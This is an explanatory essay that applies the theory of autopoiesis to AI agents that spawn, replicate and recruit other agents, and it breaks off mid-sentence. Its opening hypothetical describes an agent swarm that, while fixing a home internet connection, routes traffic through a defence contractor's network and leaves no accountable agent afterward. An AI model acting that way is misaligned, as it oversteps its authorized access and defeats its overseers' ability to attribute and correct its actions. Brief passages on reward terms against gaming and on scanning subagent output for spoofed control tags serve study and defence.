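# Self-produced boundaries in AI agent systems that spawn, replicate and recruit

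## What is a self-produced boundary, and what is it supposed to settle?

A self-produced boundary is one that a system makes and maintains by its own activity, and that the system needs to stay active. The usual example is the membrane of a living cell. The idea comes from the theory of autopoiesis (Greek for "self-making"), which the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed in the early 1970s to explain what sets living things apart.

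The theory now also bears on artificial intelligence. Some AI agents, meaning programs in which a model uses tools to pursue a task over many steps, start further agents, copy themselves to other machines or recruit agents that are already running to a common effort. This makes it hard to say where one system ends and another begins. A cell's membrane seems to fix where the cell ends without a biologist having to decide. It is an open question whether any group of AI agents has something comparable.

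### How many actors?

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a story set in 2030. A householder lets the Claude app improve a slow internet connection. The Claude agent starts seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network, and others consult an analysis service that runs GPT-7, another company's model. A cluster of small, cheap agents running the open model Qwen probes the router and surveys nearby access points, while the household's Alexa coordinates with the rest. The Qwen agents also use MeshBoost, an outside mapping service with its own AIs. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door because the home network has been piggybacking on a defence contractor's network. An agent that identified itself as a particular build of Claude authorized one of the routings. Nobody claims that agent, and the Qwen agents no longer exist.

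The number of AI actors in this story depends on whether one groups them by model, memory, maker or shared effort, all of which are sensible criteria. The Claudes could count as one actor, because all the copies started out identical, or as eighteen, because each had its own task and memory. The GPT-7 modules could be counted separately, because a different company made them, or together with the Claudes, because they worked so closely with them. The Qwen agents were weak enough that they could be counted as parts of the others.

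A self-produced boundary is supposed to settle the unit of analysis, meaning the thing to which we should attribute a behaviour, a goal or a responsibility, such as one agent, a team or a whole population of agents. The choice affects what an investigator finds. Someone who examines the agents one at a time may find only a small model that tried a default password and a larger one that trusted a bad report, while someone who examines the swarm finds a system that got into a defence contractor's network. Both descriptions can be true, but they call for different remedies.

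Arbel and colleagues split the legal side of the problem in two. "Thin" identification ties an AI's action to a human who answers for it. "Thick" identification sorts the AIs themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, which is the legal version of the unit question. As a remedy, they propose a corporation that humans own and AIs run. The story is invented, but its architecture is ordinary. Srinivasan (2026) describes an emerging pattern in which a primary agent takes a user's request, breaks it into subtasks and hands these to specialized agents, often from entirely different companies. OpenAI and Google both supply software to connect them. A swarm of seventeen is modest, since the makers of the model Kimi K2.5 advertise that it can direct up to 100 subagents.

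### The parts of an AI system

Part of the difficulty is that in a story like this, "Claude" can refer to a file, any of eighteen running programs, or a product with an app. The terms below distinguish these meanings.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers that make up an AI model; a computer can copy them as a file | All eighteen Claudes run on the same weights |
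| Instance | One running copy of a model, with its own context and task | The copy that measures the speed of the connection |
| Harness | The software around a model that gives it tools, memory and permissions and starts or stops instances | The program that lets Claude query the router and shuts a copy down when it has finished |
| Host | The computers, operating system, power and services that an AI system runs on and does not make | The data centre behind the Claude app |
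| Subagent | An agent that does part of a task under another agent's direction | A copy of Claude that reports its measurements back to the first one |
| Spawn | To start a new agent or subagent for part of a task | Claude starts seventeen copies |
| Replicate | To produce another system that can itself produce further ones | An agent installs its weights and harness on a second machine, and the new copy can do the same on a third |
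| Recruit | To bring an agent or person that already exists into a collective's activity | The Qwen agents draw in MeshBoost, which was running before they began |

A collective, in turn, is a set of agents, possibly with humans among them, that is a candidate for being treated as one unit.

The three verbs describe different ways for a collective to grow. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure around AI agents, makes nearly the same distinctions. It separates subagents that an agent creates for part of a task, which often disappear when the task is done, from copies that persist and act in their own workflows. Delegating to an existing agent is a third case, because it yields a subagent without creating a new agent. The paper uses "replicant" for both the short-lived subagents and the lasting copies, but the table uses "replicate" more narrowly. Starting a subagent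 that cannot start further agents counts as spawning, not replicating.

### How a cell makes its own edge

The theory of autopoiesis began when medical students in Santiago asked Maturana what had been common to all living systems since life began, as he recalls in Maturana and Varela's *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980). He could list features such as reproduction, heredity and growth, but he could not tell when the list was complete without already knowing what a living system was. Beer's *A Factory that Makes Itself* sorts most scientific answers into lists of ingredients and lists of characteristics. Maturana and Varela looked instead at how the production of a living thing's parts is organized.

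In a single cell, a network of chemical reactions, the metabolism, turns food into the molecules that make up the cell. Some of those molecules assemble into a membrane, which holds the rest close enough together to keep reacting. Without the membrane, they would drift off into the surrounding water, the reactions would slow down and stop, and no new membrane would form. Varela (2001), in *The Emergent Self*, calls this loop a bootstrap, in which the network makes a boundary that in turn constrains the network.

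The membrane must let food through, or the cell would starve. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) reduces the minimal case to three processes: the metabolic network, the upkeep of the boundary, and the passive diffusion of food through it. More complex cells also produce much of the machinery that controls what crosses the boundary, because their metabolism makes transport proteins that sit in the membrane and carry particular molecules across.

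Maturana and Varela turn this picture into a definition with two clauses. An autopoietic machine ("machine" is their word for any system that one can explain by the relations among its parts) is a network of processes that produces components. The production clause requires these components to interact in ways that keep regenerating the network that produced them, as enzymes do when they drive the reactions that make new enzymes. The boundary clause requires the components to also make the network a distinct thing in the space where they exist. For a cell, that is physical space, where the membrane largely separates the cell from its surroundings.

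The pattern of relations persists through all this, but the matter does not. *Defining the Environment in Organism–Environment Systems* is one of many works to quote the 1974 version of the definition by Varela, Maturana and their colleague Ricardo Uribe, in which the cell stays separable from its background only while its organization continues under a constant turnover of material. Since the definition concerns relations, it does not mention lipids or carbon, and Maturana and Varela write that a machine's components can be of any kind that sustains the right relations. That generality makes it possible to ask the question about software. The answer matters more because the two biologists held that any autopoietic physical system is alive.

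*Towards new concepts for a biological neuroscience of consciousness* reproduces the philosopher Evan Thompson's three-question test for autopoiesis. Does the system have a semipermeable boundary? Does a network of reactions inside the boundary produce the system's components? Do the boundary and the network depend on each other? A bacterium and an amoeba meet all three criteria. A virus and a crystal have an edge, but no network within it that produces their components. An autocatalytic set, which is a group of molecules that speed up one another's formation, has the network but lacks the boundary. The mitochondrion, the small body that supplies a cell with energy, shows that having a membrane with reactions inside it is not enough. It has both, but they do not produce each other in the required way, because the surrounding cell makes most of the mitochondrion's proteins.

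### The car factory

The opposite of autopoiesis is allopoiesis, the production of something other than oneself. Maturana and Varela use the car as their example. Many linked processes go on in a running car, but other processes elsewhere made its pistons and doors. *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (2026) uses the example of a car factory, which produces cars, not more factories, and classes most traditional computation as allopoietic too. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) classes clocks, robots and computers as allopoietic because an external agent produces and organizes their components.

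The factory is the better comparison for AI agents, because it is productive and usually has a fence. Without the fence, thieves would carry off the tools and production would suffer. But a contractor built the fence, so the factory depends on a boundary it didn't produce. A cell, by contrast, produces its boundary along with the machinery inside it.

A thermostat fails for a related reason. It uses feedback to hold a room's temperature steady, but it does nothing to counter its own wear and corrosion. On Maturana and Varela's account, an autopoietic system keeps its own organization constant.

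### Closure, a wider idea

Varela came to see autopoiesis as one case of a more general property, which *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (Varela, 1979) calls organizational closure. Under his definition, which *Embodied cognition and circular causality* (Vernon, Lowe and colleagues, 2015) quotes in full, a system is organizationally closed if its processes form a network in which they depend on one another for their own generation, and if together they make up a unit recognizable in the domain where they occur. Put simply, the system's processes sustain one another. Unlike autopoiesis, organizational closure does not require the system to manufacture its own physical parts.

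That relaxation admits systems with no physical boundary of their own. In *The Emergent Self*, Varela counts the nervous and immune systems as closed networks, and he stresses that the immune system has no fixed place in the body. He argues that if the immune system existed only to fight invaders, it should shrink to nothing without them, but mice raised without any outside challenge still develop normal immune systems. This finding counts against the purely defensive view of immunity, but it supports closure less strongly, because a network could also develop from an inherited plan.

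Whitaker (1995) reports in *The Observer #10* that Varela accepted that a society might be organizationally closed but denied that it could be autopoietic, because he found it far-fetched to describe social interactions as the production of components. A collective of AI agents could likewise be organizationally closed without being autopoietic, so refuting the claim that it is autopoietic would not rule out closure.

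A system can be closed without being isolated, as a cell is when it constantly takes in food and gives off waste. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, trace part of the idea to the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who wrote of systems "open to energy but closed to information and control". They list eight related notions of closure from different research traditions and complain that people regularly confuse closure with feedback loops or recursive algorithms. One of the eight, closure of constraints, is perhaps the easiest to apply. A constraint channels a process while staying roughly unchanged itself, as an enzyme or a membrane does. *A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) describes a system as closed in this sense when each of its constraints is regenerated by processes that depend on the other constraints.

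Vernon and colleagues reserve "organizational closure" for systems with some form of self-production and call the looser case "operational closure". This report uses Varela's wider sense from 1979.

*Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) points out that processes vital to a cell's closure may run across the membrane or even outside it. Fungi, for instance, release enzymes that digest food in the soil around them. So even in cells, the clearest biological case, the self-sustaining network can extend beyond the membrane.

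### Who makes the boundary?

A bacterium in a glass dish can sit inside three boundaries. A biologist has drawn a circle on the glass to mark the region of interest, the rim of the dish keeps the culture in, and the bacterium has its own membrane. Each boundary has a different maker, and an AI system can have counterparts of all three.

An analyst can draw a boundary wherever it helps an inquiry, and moving it changes nothing in the system. *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same* gives an example in which a single model writes code in some contexts and critiques in others, with separate training for each. Because the model can distinguish the contexts, its behaviour may settle into two distinct patterns, and it could be useful to think of it as two agents. Somebody worried about theft of the weights would be right to count one model.

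A boundary imposed by a designer or host, like the rim of the dish, has effects whether or not anyone is studying the system. If a harness gives an instance access to only one folder, the operating system blocks it from opening a file in another. The company that runs the service can cap how many subagents an agent may start. But the agents did not build these limits, and an engineer can remove them without checking whether the agents still function.

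Some systems produce their own boundary, as a cell produces its membrane. Two thought experiments help to distinguish this kind of boundary from an imposed one. In the first, we stop the system's activity and see whether the boundary decays. In the second, we remove the boundary and see whether the activity fails. A cell's membrane passes both tests, because a dead cell cannot repair its membrane and a cell without one soon dies. A restricted folder usually fails both, because the restriction outlasts the agent and the agent would carry on without it, possibly with more success. The factory fence fails the first test, since it would stand for years around an idle plant, but it may well pass the second, since production could fail without it.

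In the household story, companies, apps and accounts set the boundaries between systems. Nothing in the story shows the swarm maintaining a boundary of its own. By this criterion, the eighteen Claudes and their helpers would not be one self-bounded system, however closely they cooperated, though there could still be good reasons to hold somebody responsible for the whole group.

A boundary such as the membrane looks like an objective answer to the unit question because, unlike the pen circle, it does not seem to depend on anyone's decision. Maturana and Varela say that an observer sets the boundary of an allopoietic machine by specifying what counts as its input and output. A trailer, for example, is part of the car for someone looking for a parking space, but not for someone reading the engine warranty. Maturana and Varela argue that an autopoietic machine specifies its own boundary as it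 produces itself, so its identity does not depend on its interactions with an observer. Varela says that a cell needs no external agent to notice it.

An experiment can show that a biologist has drawn a bacterium's boundary in the wrong place. If the line ran halfway through the interior, it would mark off something that does not maintain itself, and cutting along it would reveal the mistake. No experiment could show in the same way whether a trailer is part of the car pulling it.

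If the idea carries over to AI, investigators could determine the number of actors in a swarm much as they count the bacteria in a drop of water. A prosecutor and an engineer should then arrive at the same count despite their different interests. It is disputed whether the count would be independent of the observer's choice, and some of the grounds for doubt come from the theory itself. Whitaker (1998), in *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica*, quotes Varela calling autopoietic and allopoietic descriptions of a system complementary, "depending on the observer's needs".

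A more immediate obstacle is that the copies of Claude in the story may run on chips in several cities, next to unrelated programs, so no physical membrane could enclose them. If such a collective produces its own boundary, that boundary must be something other than a physical barrier.

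## Can rules of membership do the work of a membrane?

Rules of membership can do most of what a membrane does, provided that the members apply the rules themselves and could not continue without them. A membership boundary is the distinction between members and everyone else. The members of a chess club, for example, maintain one by voting on applicants and dropping people who stop paying, and the boundary stays the same when the club moves to another pub. A collective of software agents might produce the same kind of boundary.

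A cell needs its membrane, but the chess club's members could play without the club. How much a set of rules must do to be comparable to a membrane depends on what exactly a membrane does. A small computer program from 1974 can help answer that, because it contains a membrane and very little else.

### A cell on a grid

*Autopoiesis* (Varela, Maturana and Uribe, 1974) describes a program in which particles wander at random on a flat grid. Nearly all are substrate, the raw material. One or a few are catalysts, which turn substrate into building blocks without being changed themselves.

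1. When two substrate particles lie next to a catalyst, they can fuse into a single "link". Each catalyst makes at most one link per time step. Two particles have become one, so a hole opens up, and more substrate can move into it.
2. Links join into chains, and a bonded link stops moving. Now and then a chain closes into a ring with a catalyst inside.
3. Substrate can slip through a single layer of bonded links. Catalysts and loose links cannot.
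4. Every link, bonded or loose, has the same small chance at each step of falling apart into two substrate particles. Sooner or later this opens a gap in the ring.
5. Meanwhile substrate has drifted in, and the catalyst has turned some of it into new links. The ring traps these, and when one of them wanders to the gap it bonds there and closes it.

The ring needs roughly ten links to enclose any space. If links decay with a probability above about 0.01 per step, no ring survives. Decay also limits the ring's size, because a longer chain loses more links per step while repairs still depend on random movement. If someone stops the program while the ring is closed, it looks the same on screen, but Varela, Maturana and Uribe class what remains with crystals. The ring counts as part of an autopoietic system only while the particles keep rebuilding it.

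When McMullin and Varela (1997) rebuilt the program, they found that it also needed a rule that the original paper did not mention, which they recovered from unpublished source code. The rule stops loose links from bonding to each other near an existing chain. Without it, the spare links inside the ring clump together and are no longer free to fill a gap. So even in this simple model, a boundary that repairs itself needs a stock of unused parts in the right place.

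Battle, in *Artificial Life as Controlled Disequilibrium*, condenses the program to three reactions, where K is the catalyst, S the substrate and L a link:

- K + 2S → K + L (production)
- L → 2S (decay)
- Lₙ + L → Lₙ₊₁ (bonding, which lengthens a chain of n links by one)

Battle then deleted the bonding reaction so that no ring could form. In a version with freely moving particles that started with 500 substrate particles, the system held an average of 12.46 links over half an hour with bonding and 17.56 without it. Production rose without the membrane because the ring had been slowing the flow of substrate to the catalyst. Battle sees stability as the ring's benefit. In a simplified set of equations, the number of links settled at about 6.6 with a boundary, regardless of the starting amount of substrate (within the range tested), and at about 16 without one, where it did depend on the starting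 amount. However, Battle had written the feedback into those equations by letting less substrate through as links accumulated.

Unlike in a living cell, production in the model continues without the membrane, and only the enclosure is lost. Anyone who claims that a system needs its boundary therefore has to say what it needs the boundary for.

### The checklist and its hidden geometry

The 1974 paper ends with a six-point key for deciding whether something is autopoietic. In *Autopoiesis Checklist*, Whitaker (2001) calls the key concise but not clear, and adds plain-language questions to each point.

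| Step | What the observer must establish | Does it assume physical space? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One can find the thing's boundary by interacting with it | No; a refused request can mark an edge as well as a wall can |
| 2 | One can describe its components | No |
| 3 | Relations among the components' properties account for how they interact and change | No |
| 4 | The boundary's components form it through "preferential neighborhood relations" and interactions among themselves | Yes, if neighbours have to lie side by side |
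| 5 | The thing's components produce the boundary's components, from earlier components or from material that enters through the boundary | Partly; production need not be spatial, but entering through something suggests a place |
| 6 | The components also produce all the others, except permanent ones that production needs | No |

If a thing fails step 1, we can't say anything about it, and if it fails any later step, it is not autopoietic. Step 4 is to check whether the parts of the supposed boundary hold together through their own interactions. If they don't, the observer has drawn the boundary and mistaken it for a feature of the thing itself.

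Whitaker paraphrases step 4 as a test of whether the parts belong to the boundary because of their interrelationships and interactions, and doesn't mention distance. The original paper partly supports this reading, since it allows physical space to be replaced with "any space" and molecules with any entities that have suitable properties. For agents, the natural replacement for physical space is a network in which two agents are neighbours if they accept each other's messages. An agent that accepts messages from strangers is then a gap in the ring, even if the other nine check everything.

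The translation is a little too simple, however. The paper's example of another space is the two-dimensional grid, where a ring works because a catalyst cannot jump over it. On a network, a message can go from any machine to any other. Every member therefore has to exclude outsiders itself, whereas the membrane does this for a particle in the middle of a cell.

Step 6 exempts a component from having to be produced by the system if it is permanent and production needs it. The catalyst qualifies, since nothing in the model makes or destroys it. Someone could claim the same exemption for an AI model's weights, which every instance uses and no instance made.

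### Staying separate without a wall

A simulation can test whether self-producing things need an enclosing surface. *Autocatalysis, Autopoiesis, and the Opportunity Cost of Individuality* (2024) describes a simulated sealed cube that contains 1,000 food particles and two seeds, one red and one blue. Each seed is a "hub" particle, which can turn two food particles into one "strand" particle that may bond to it or float away. A hub can also split into two hubs by consuming two strands bonded to it. Hubs and strands eventually decay into food. Bonds hold the growing structure together as a branching web. All the web's particles touch the surrounding fluid, and two webs can pass through each other, so the web has no topological boundary, meaning a surface that separates an interior from an exterior.

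The experimenters used a test proposed by McMullin, which puts two identical specimens together to see whether each keeps producing itself as a separate thing. Every new particle inherited the colour of the hub that made it. Colour did not affect the reactions and was used only to trace where particles came from. The experimenters counted any set of bonded particles with at least one hub as one individual. Then they closed off, one by one, the ways material from elsewhere could join a web.

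| What could join a web from outside | What happened | Share of all material in the webs |
|---|---|---|
| Broken-off fragments and loose strand particles | Red and blue merged into one mass that kept breaking up and rejoining | 97% |
| Loose strand particles only | About 65 small webs, each with hubs of a single colour but strand particles of both | 81% |
| Neither | About 54 still smaller webs, each of one colour throughout | 61% |

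In the last version, the webs stayed distinct even though they had no walls, no labels and no way to distinguish red from blue. A particle could join a web only if that web had made it. The paper calls this a metabolic boundary. In AI agent terms, webs in the last version grow only by spawning, while those in the first also recruit whatever they bump into. A collective of agents that worked only with instances it had started would have much the same kind of boundary, if it could keep track of which instances those were.

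Staying separate put the webs at a disadvantage, which is the "opportunity cost" in the title. The merged mass could use ready-made parts, while the separate webs had to wait until those parts decayed into food and then build them again. Each row of the table comes from one sample run, chosen because both colours survived, so the exact percentages are weak evidence, but the direction of the difference follows from the mechanism. However, the cube contained nothing harmful, so the runs could not show the benefit of keeping out parasites or saboteurs, which is likely to be the main reason for AI agents to have a boundary.

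The result shows that the webs can stay distinct without a wall. It is weaker evidence that they *made* their boundary, since the experimenters closed the routes by setting two probabilities to zero and the webs did nothing to keep strangers out. The particles' activity didn't depend on the boundary either. There was more activity with the routes open, and only the separate individuals disappeared. The middle version would also be autopoietic if strand particles counted as food, which the paper accepts as a possibility.

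In *The necessity of extended autopoiesis*, Virgo (2019) distinguishes the network of processes that makes up an organism from the organism's body. On this "extended" reading of autopoiesis, the network reaches beyond the body. Virgo concludes that the body is a biological solution to the problem of how an organism keeps itself separate from its surroundings and from other organisms while still interacting with them. If that is right, the membrane has two jobs that are easy to confuse. It marks a cell off as one thing in space, and it helps keep the cell's processes going. The boundary that marks off a system need not enclose everything that sustains it, and a system might do either job in some other way.

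Villalobos and Razeto-Barry (2020), in *Are living beings extended autopoietic systems?*, accept that the extended reading has some basis in the original texts, but they think it misrepresents the theory's concept of a living being. They propose to put the body back into the definition. This would exclude a bodiless collective from the class of living things, but it wouldn't show that the collective had failed to keep itself distinct.

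### When the components are messages

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann went furthest in describing a system without a physical boundary. In *Social Systems* (1984) he proposed that a society consists of communications, and that the people who make them belong to its environment. A court ruling cites earlier rulings and gives later courts something to cite. A payment lets its recipient pay somebody else. Each communication depends on earlier ones and leads to more, and in this sense a social system produces its own components. Its boundary is the difference between what counts as a contribution and what doesn't. A judge's remark about the weather doesn't count as a contribution to the law, even if the judge makes it from the bench while giving a ruling, and later courts won't follow it.

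Maturana did not want "autopoiesis" stretched this far. *Multi-Agent Modeling of Dynamical Systems* (2016) reports that in 2011 he answered critics by explaining again that he had coined the word for the molecular processes through which living things exist as autonomous entities. He also criticized Luhmann in particular, arguing that people, not other messages, produce messages, so a theory that puts people outside the system leaves out the producers.

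Varela's doubts about autopoietic societies apply to firms as well. A school of management theory in Valparaíso had applied autopoiesis to companies since 1977. *Imperfect Knowledge Management* (2025), which studies a Chilean manufacturer, quotes Varela's 1989 protest that autopoiesis concerns relations of production and topological boundaries, and that people who extend it confuse it with autonomy. The study finds good reason for his doubt, because a company's components are related but don't produce one another. For example, an accounts department doesn't produce the accountants who work in it.

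One answer is to drop the word "autopoiesis" and claim only organizational closure, as Varela did for societies. Others would keep more of the theory. Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, place autopoiesis in a wider tradition that studies living systems primarily through their organization, rather than looking only at the intrinsic properties of their parts.

Varela's objection is also weaker for AI agents than for accountants, because an agent with the right permissions can start another instance, and a group of agents can issue the keys that make an agent a member. Both are production in a fairly ordinary sense, although they produce a running program or a piece of data, and Maturana would still have objected that neither is a molecule. Anyone who claims that a collective makes its own boundary should still be able to identify the members that make it,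 a demand from Maturana's dispute with Luhmann that I think is worth keeping in any version.

### A test in five parts

The model, the simulation and the dispute over Luhmann suggest five conditions that a membership boundary should meet before anyone compares it to a membrane.

1. The members produce the means of admission. Whatever lets an agent in, such as a key or a signed entry on a list, comes from current members. This is step 5 of the 1974 key, applied to credentials where the original had links.
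2. Those means decide who takes part. If agents without a badge do the same work as agents with one, the badge is decoration, and an observer who counts badges has drawn the boundary.
3. The members recognize outsiders and keep them out, including outsiders identical to themselves. A message board on which any agent can post has users, but it has no outsiders.
4. The members repair the boundary when it suffers damage. Nave (2022), in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, holds that living systems differ from machines in the continual destruction and regeneration of their boundaries. A credential that lasted for ever would never put this to the test.
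5. The collective fails if the boundary does. "Fails" has to refer to something that one can measure without looking at the membership list, such as whether the work gets done. Otherwise the condition is trivial, because a group with no boundary has no members by definition.

The last condition is severe. A living cell meets it, but Battle's catalyst, which worked faster without a ring, does not.

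The test also separates a membership boundary from other kinds of closure. *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* proposes a piece of software as a candidate for the first provably autopoietic building block. (A company called Autopoetic supported the work, and a patent is pending.) In this system a set of evaluators all score the same incoming signal. In simplified form, evaluator i responds with x − cᵢ + mᵢ, where x is the signal, cᵢ the evaluator's competence and mᵢ a correction that it has learned. The system then compares each response with the group's average:

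average response − response of i = (cᵢ − average c) + (average m − mᵢ)

The signal x drops out because it is the same for every evaluator, so what the evaluators learn depends only on the differences among them. The paper takes this as proof of organizational closure. But whoever sets up the system lists the evaluators before it starts. Although the paper suggests that evaluators could come and go while the learned corrections persist, it gives them no way to admit or refuse anyone. The system therefore does not meet the first condition, even if its learning is closed.

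### Ten agents with ten-hour credentials

Suppose ten agents maintain a large codebase. They keep a shared record of who is changing what, and without it they would constantly undo one another's work. Only members, the agents with valid credentials, may write to the record. Each member keeps its own copy and ignores entries from non-members. Credentials expire after ten hours. Three current members must sign to renew a credential or issue one to a newcomer, and a member may be one of the three signers for its own renewal. Before signing, members check the record to see whether the applicant has been doing its share.

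The group has to renew ten credentials every ten hours. That takes thirty signatures, or three per member if they divide the work evenly. If everyone stops signing, the boundary is gone within ten hours.

The group's ten members make the credentials needed to write to its record. Another agent with the same weights and instructions cannot write to the record without a credential, even if it believes it is a member. When members crash, any three survivors can admit replacements, so the group can recover from losing seven members at once.

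The group needs its boundary. If the members started to accept entries from anyone, strangers would fill the record with false reports, and the agents would begin to overwrite each other's work and lose their grounds for deciding whom to renew. The boundary protects the record that the members use to maintain it, so the two would fail together. This mutual dependence arises from the details of the job. If each agent could do its part alone, losing the boundary would be a nuisance at most, as it would be for a chess club.

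Requiring three signatures is a compromise. If renewal takes k signatures in a group of n, the group can survive the loss of n − k members, and it takes k corrupt members to let an outsider in. In a group of ten, requiring eight signatures instead of three would prevent seven corrupt members from admitting an outsider, but the group could not survive the loss of three members. The lower threshold also lets any three members keep renewing one another indefinitely, whatever the other seven think of them.

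Suppose instead that the company that runs the servers issues the credentials. They still last ten hours, and the members still check them before accepting an entry. Someone who watched the group for a week might notice no difference in who took part. The credentials still keep strangers out, and the job still fails if the checks fail. But the company makes the credentials and replaces lost ones, so the group does not meet the conditions on production and repair.

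If eight of the ten agents crash when members issue the credentials, the remaining two cannot collect the three signatures needed to renew their own credentials or admit another agent. If one credential has four hours left and the other nine, the group has one member after four hours and none after nine. Both programs may still be running and as capable as before, but they can't restore the group under its own rules. If the company issues the credentials instead, the two remaining agents renew theirs as usual, and the company can add eight more at any time.

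An engineer could rescue the first group by issuing a third credential by hand. One rescue would count little against the group, since a patient saved by a surgeon is still an organism. Needing the engineer every week would count for more. It also matters little that a human may have chosen the number three, because the test concerns who makes and repairs the boundary once the system is running. Varela, Maturana and Uribe likewise wrote the reactions for their particles.

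If the ten agents passed the test, they would be a good candidate for organizational closure. They still would not be autopoietic, because a signature lets an existing agent join the group but does not produce it. A further question is whether a group running on somebody else's computers can produce itself at all.

### Worms that shut the door behind them

Malicious software excluded rivals long before AI agents existed. Some older worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, deleted competing malware from the machines they infected, or closed the security hole they had used to get in so that nobody else could use it.

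These worms meet some of the conditions. Each copy carries the code that installs the next one, so the existing copies produce the means of admission, even though a human wrote the original. Infection determines which machines take part. The worms also kept out the rivals that their programmers had anticipated. Repair is more doubtful. If an owner cleans a machine, another copy may reinfect it, but if the routine that excludes rivals breaks in one copy, the others don't repair it.

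Worms that delete their competitors do not depend on that routine to spread. Without it, a worm would have to share its machines and would lose some of them to rivals that delete competitors, but it could still spread. Each copy guards the machine it occupies, and the copies do not jointly maintain a boundary around the population. A single surviving copy can restart the whole population, whereas the last two of the ten agents could not restart their group.

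## Who draws the boundary when an agent creates subagents?

In most current products, people draw the boundary. An agent may decide whether to create a subagent and what to ask of it, but the company that makes the harness and the people who configure it decide what kinds of subagent the agent can create, what the subagent can access and what it can send back. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, works this way, and its manuals are detailed enough to trace each decision.

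### An ordinary spawn

Suppose a developer asks Claude to repair the checkout page of an online shop, and Claude wants another agent to review the repair.

1. Somebody has already defined a reviewer. In Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a definition is a text file with a name, a description of when to use the subagent, and its instructions. It can also specify a model and a list of tools. Where several definitions share a name, the one from the organization's administrators takes priority, followed by those for the session, the project, the user and any plugin.
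2. Claude compares the job with the descriptions on offer, decides to delegate, and writes the task as a piece of text. The developer can force this choice by naming the reviewer, or prevent it with a setting that denies Claude the tool for starting subagents.
3. The harness starts a new instance. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, this instance normally begins without the parent's conversation. Its context holds its own instructions, the text of the task, the project's standing notes and the descriptions of its tools. If Claude forgot to mention the error message that prompted the repair, the reviewer doesn't know about it. (Claude can also start a "fork", which copies the whole conversation so far.) The definition may cap the number of turns.
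4. The reviewer reads files and reaches a verdict. Only its final message goes back to Claude. Before Claude reads it, the harness scans it for text that imitates the harness's own control tags or the start of a new turn, and disarms what it finds.
5. The instance stops. If it ran out of turns, the harness marks its output as partial, and the developer can resume it later under the same identifier.

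The harness treats the reviewer a little like an outsider by scanning the final message. But the two are billed together, since the reviewer's requests count towards the same usage limit as Claude's. Neither Claude nor the reviewer chose either arrangement.

Claude comes closest to drawing the boundary itself when a user asks it to write a subagent definition. The harness watches the folder that holds these definitions, detects a new file within a few seconds, and makes the subagent available for the next delegation. But it watches only folders that existed when the session began. If Claude had to create the folder as well, the new subagent stays unavailable, and so outside Claude's system, until somebody restarts the program.

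### From one reviewer to ten thousand agents

In Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the habit of spawning is itself a product of training. The Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, trained an "orchestrator", the agent that directs the others, by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. The score had three parts:

r = λ₁ · r(parallel) + λ₂ · r(finish) + r(performance)

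The first term rewards creating subagents, because an orchestrator without this reward tends to end up doing everything itself. The middle term rewards subtasks that subagents complete. Without it, the orchestrator could collect the first reward by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do. The last term measures how well the whole task went. During training, the team reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so only the last term counted by the end. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the orchestrator and its subagents scored 78.4%, against 60.6% for K2.5 working alone.

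The Kimi Team kept the subagents fixed during this training and treated their answers as observations of the environment, like a web page. They did this because it is hard to tell which agent is to blame when a team fails, and a correct answer doesn't mean that every subagent did well. The boundary of the learning system therefore ran between the orchestrator and its subagents, although a Kimi customer uses them all as one product.

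Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* gives limits of 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps. The company's *Agent Swarm* page gives newer figures of 300 and 4,000, and describes the team's structure as designed by AI, not humans. That description is fair for the division of labour, since the orchestrator decides how many subagents to start, when to start them, and what specialities to give them. But Moonshot AI built the interface through which the orchestrator creates them.

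OpenAI has run far larger teams. In September 2026, one of its internal models solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that, under the standard equations, a fluid that starts at rest can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. Agents could communicate within their group, and the researchers gave different groups different versions of the problem. After nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and told them the result. Partway through, the researchers replaced the model with a further trained version. They also used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others, including the group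 that succeeded.

The agents sent one another 2.7 million messages while working on the proof, but according to OpenAI, the researchers decided which agents worked together. This makes it hard to say which unit proved the theorem. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), which models how populations of agents grow, counts a controller and its internal subagents as one unit "when they act as one system". This rule works well enough for Claude and its reviewer. For the 10,000 agents, it mostly restates the question, because they acted together but partly on ideas from other groups.

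Zhu and Cai (2026) give a broader answer in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents. They take the unit to be the whole configured system, S = (M, H, E, U), which consists of the model, the harness, the environment, and the user or institution that delegates the work. They reason that a different set of commands can make a programming agent perform better or worse even though its weights stay the same, so it would be wrong to credit the result to the model alone. On this view, OpenAI is part of the unit, as the institution that set the task. Neither this way of counting nor the narrower one depends on anything the agents do to keep others out.

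### Moving the decision inside

In the corporation that Arbel and colleagues propose, AIs would help decide which agents belong. The human owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could then grant limited permissions to subordinate AIs. A careless manager might lose the company's assets to a subagent with different goals, so managers would have good reason to test and audit the agents they admitted. The law would still create the company, and the owner would choose the first manager.

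In *Dalek*, Xie (2026) attempts a more radical design, a software machine whose own parts install, retire and pass on its other parts. Xie starts from the same weakness as the missing folder. An agent can write new code, but a loader, a deployment script or a human operator determines whether that code survives a restart, goes into a copy, or counts as part of the agent. A company that deploys the same model and prompt twice also decides whether it has one agent or two. Xie argues that nobody can check whether an agent modifies itself until somebody has said what the agent includes.

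Xie sets four obligations for a machine about which one could make that claim.

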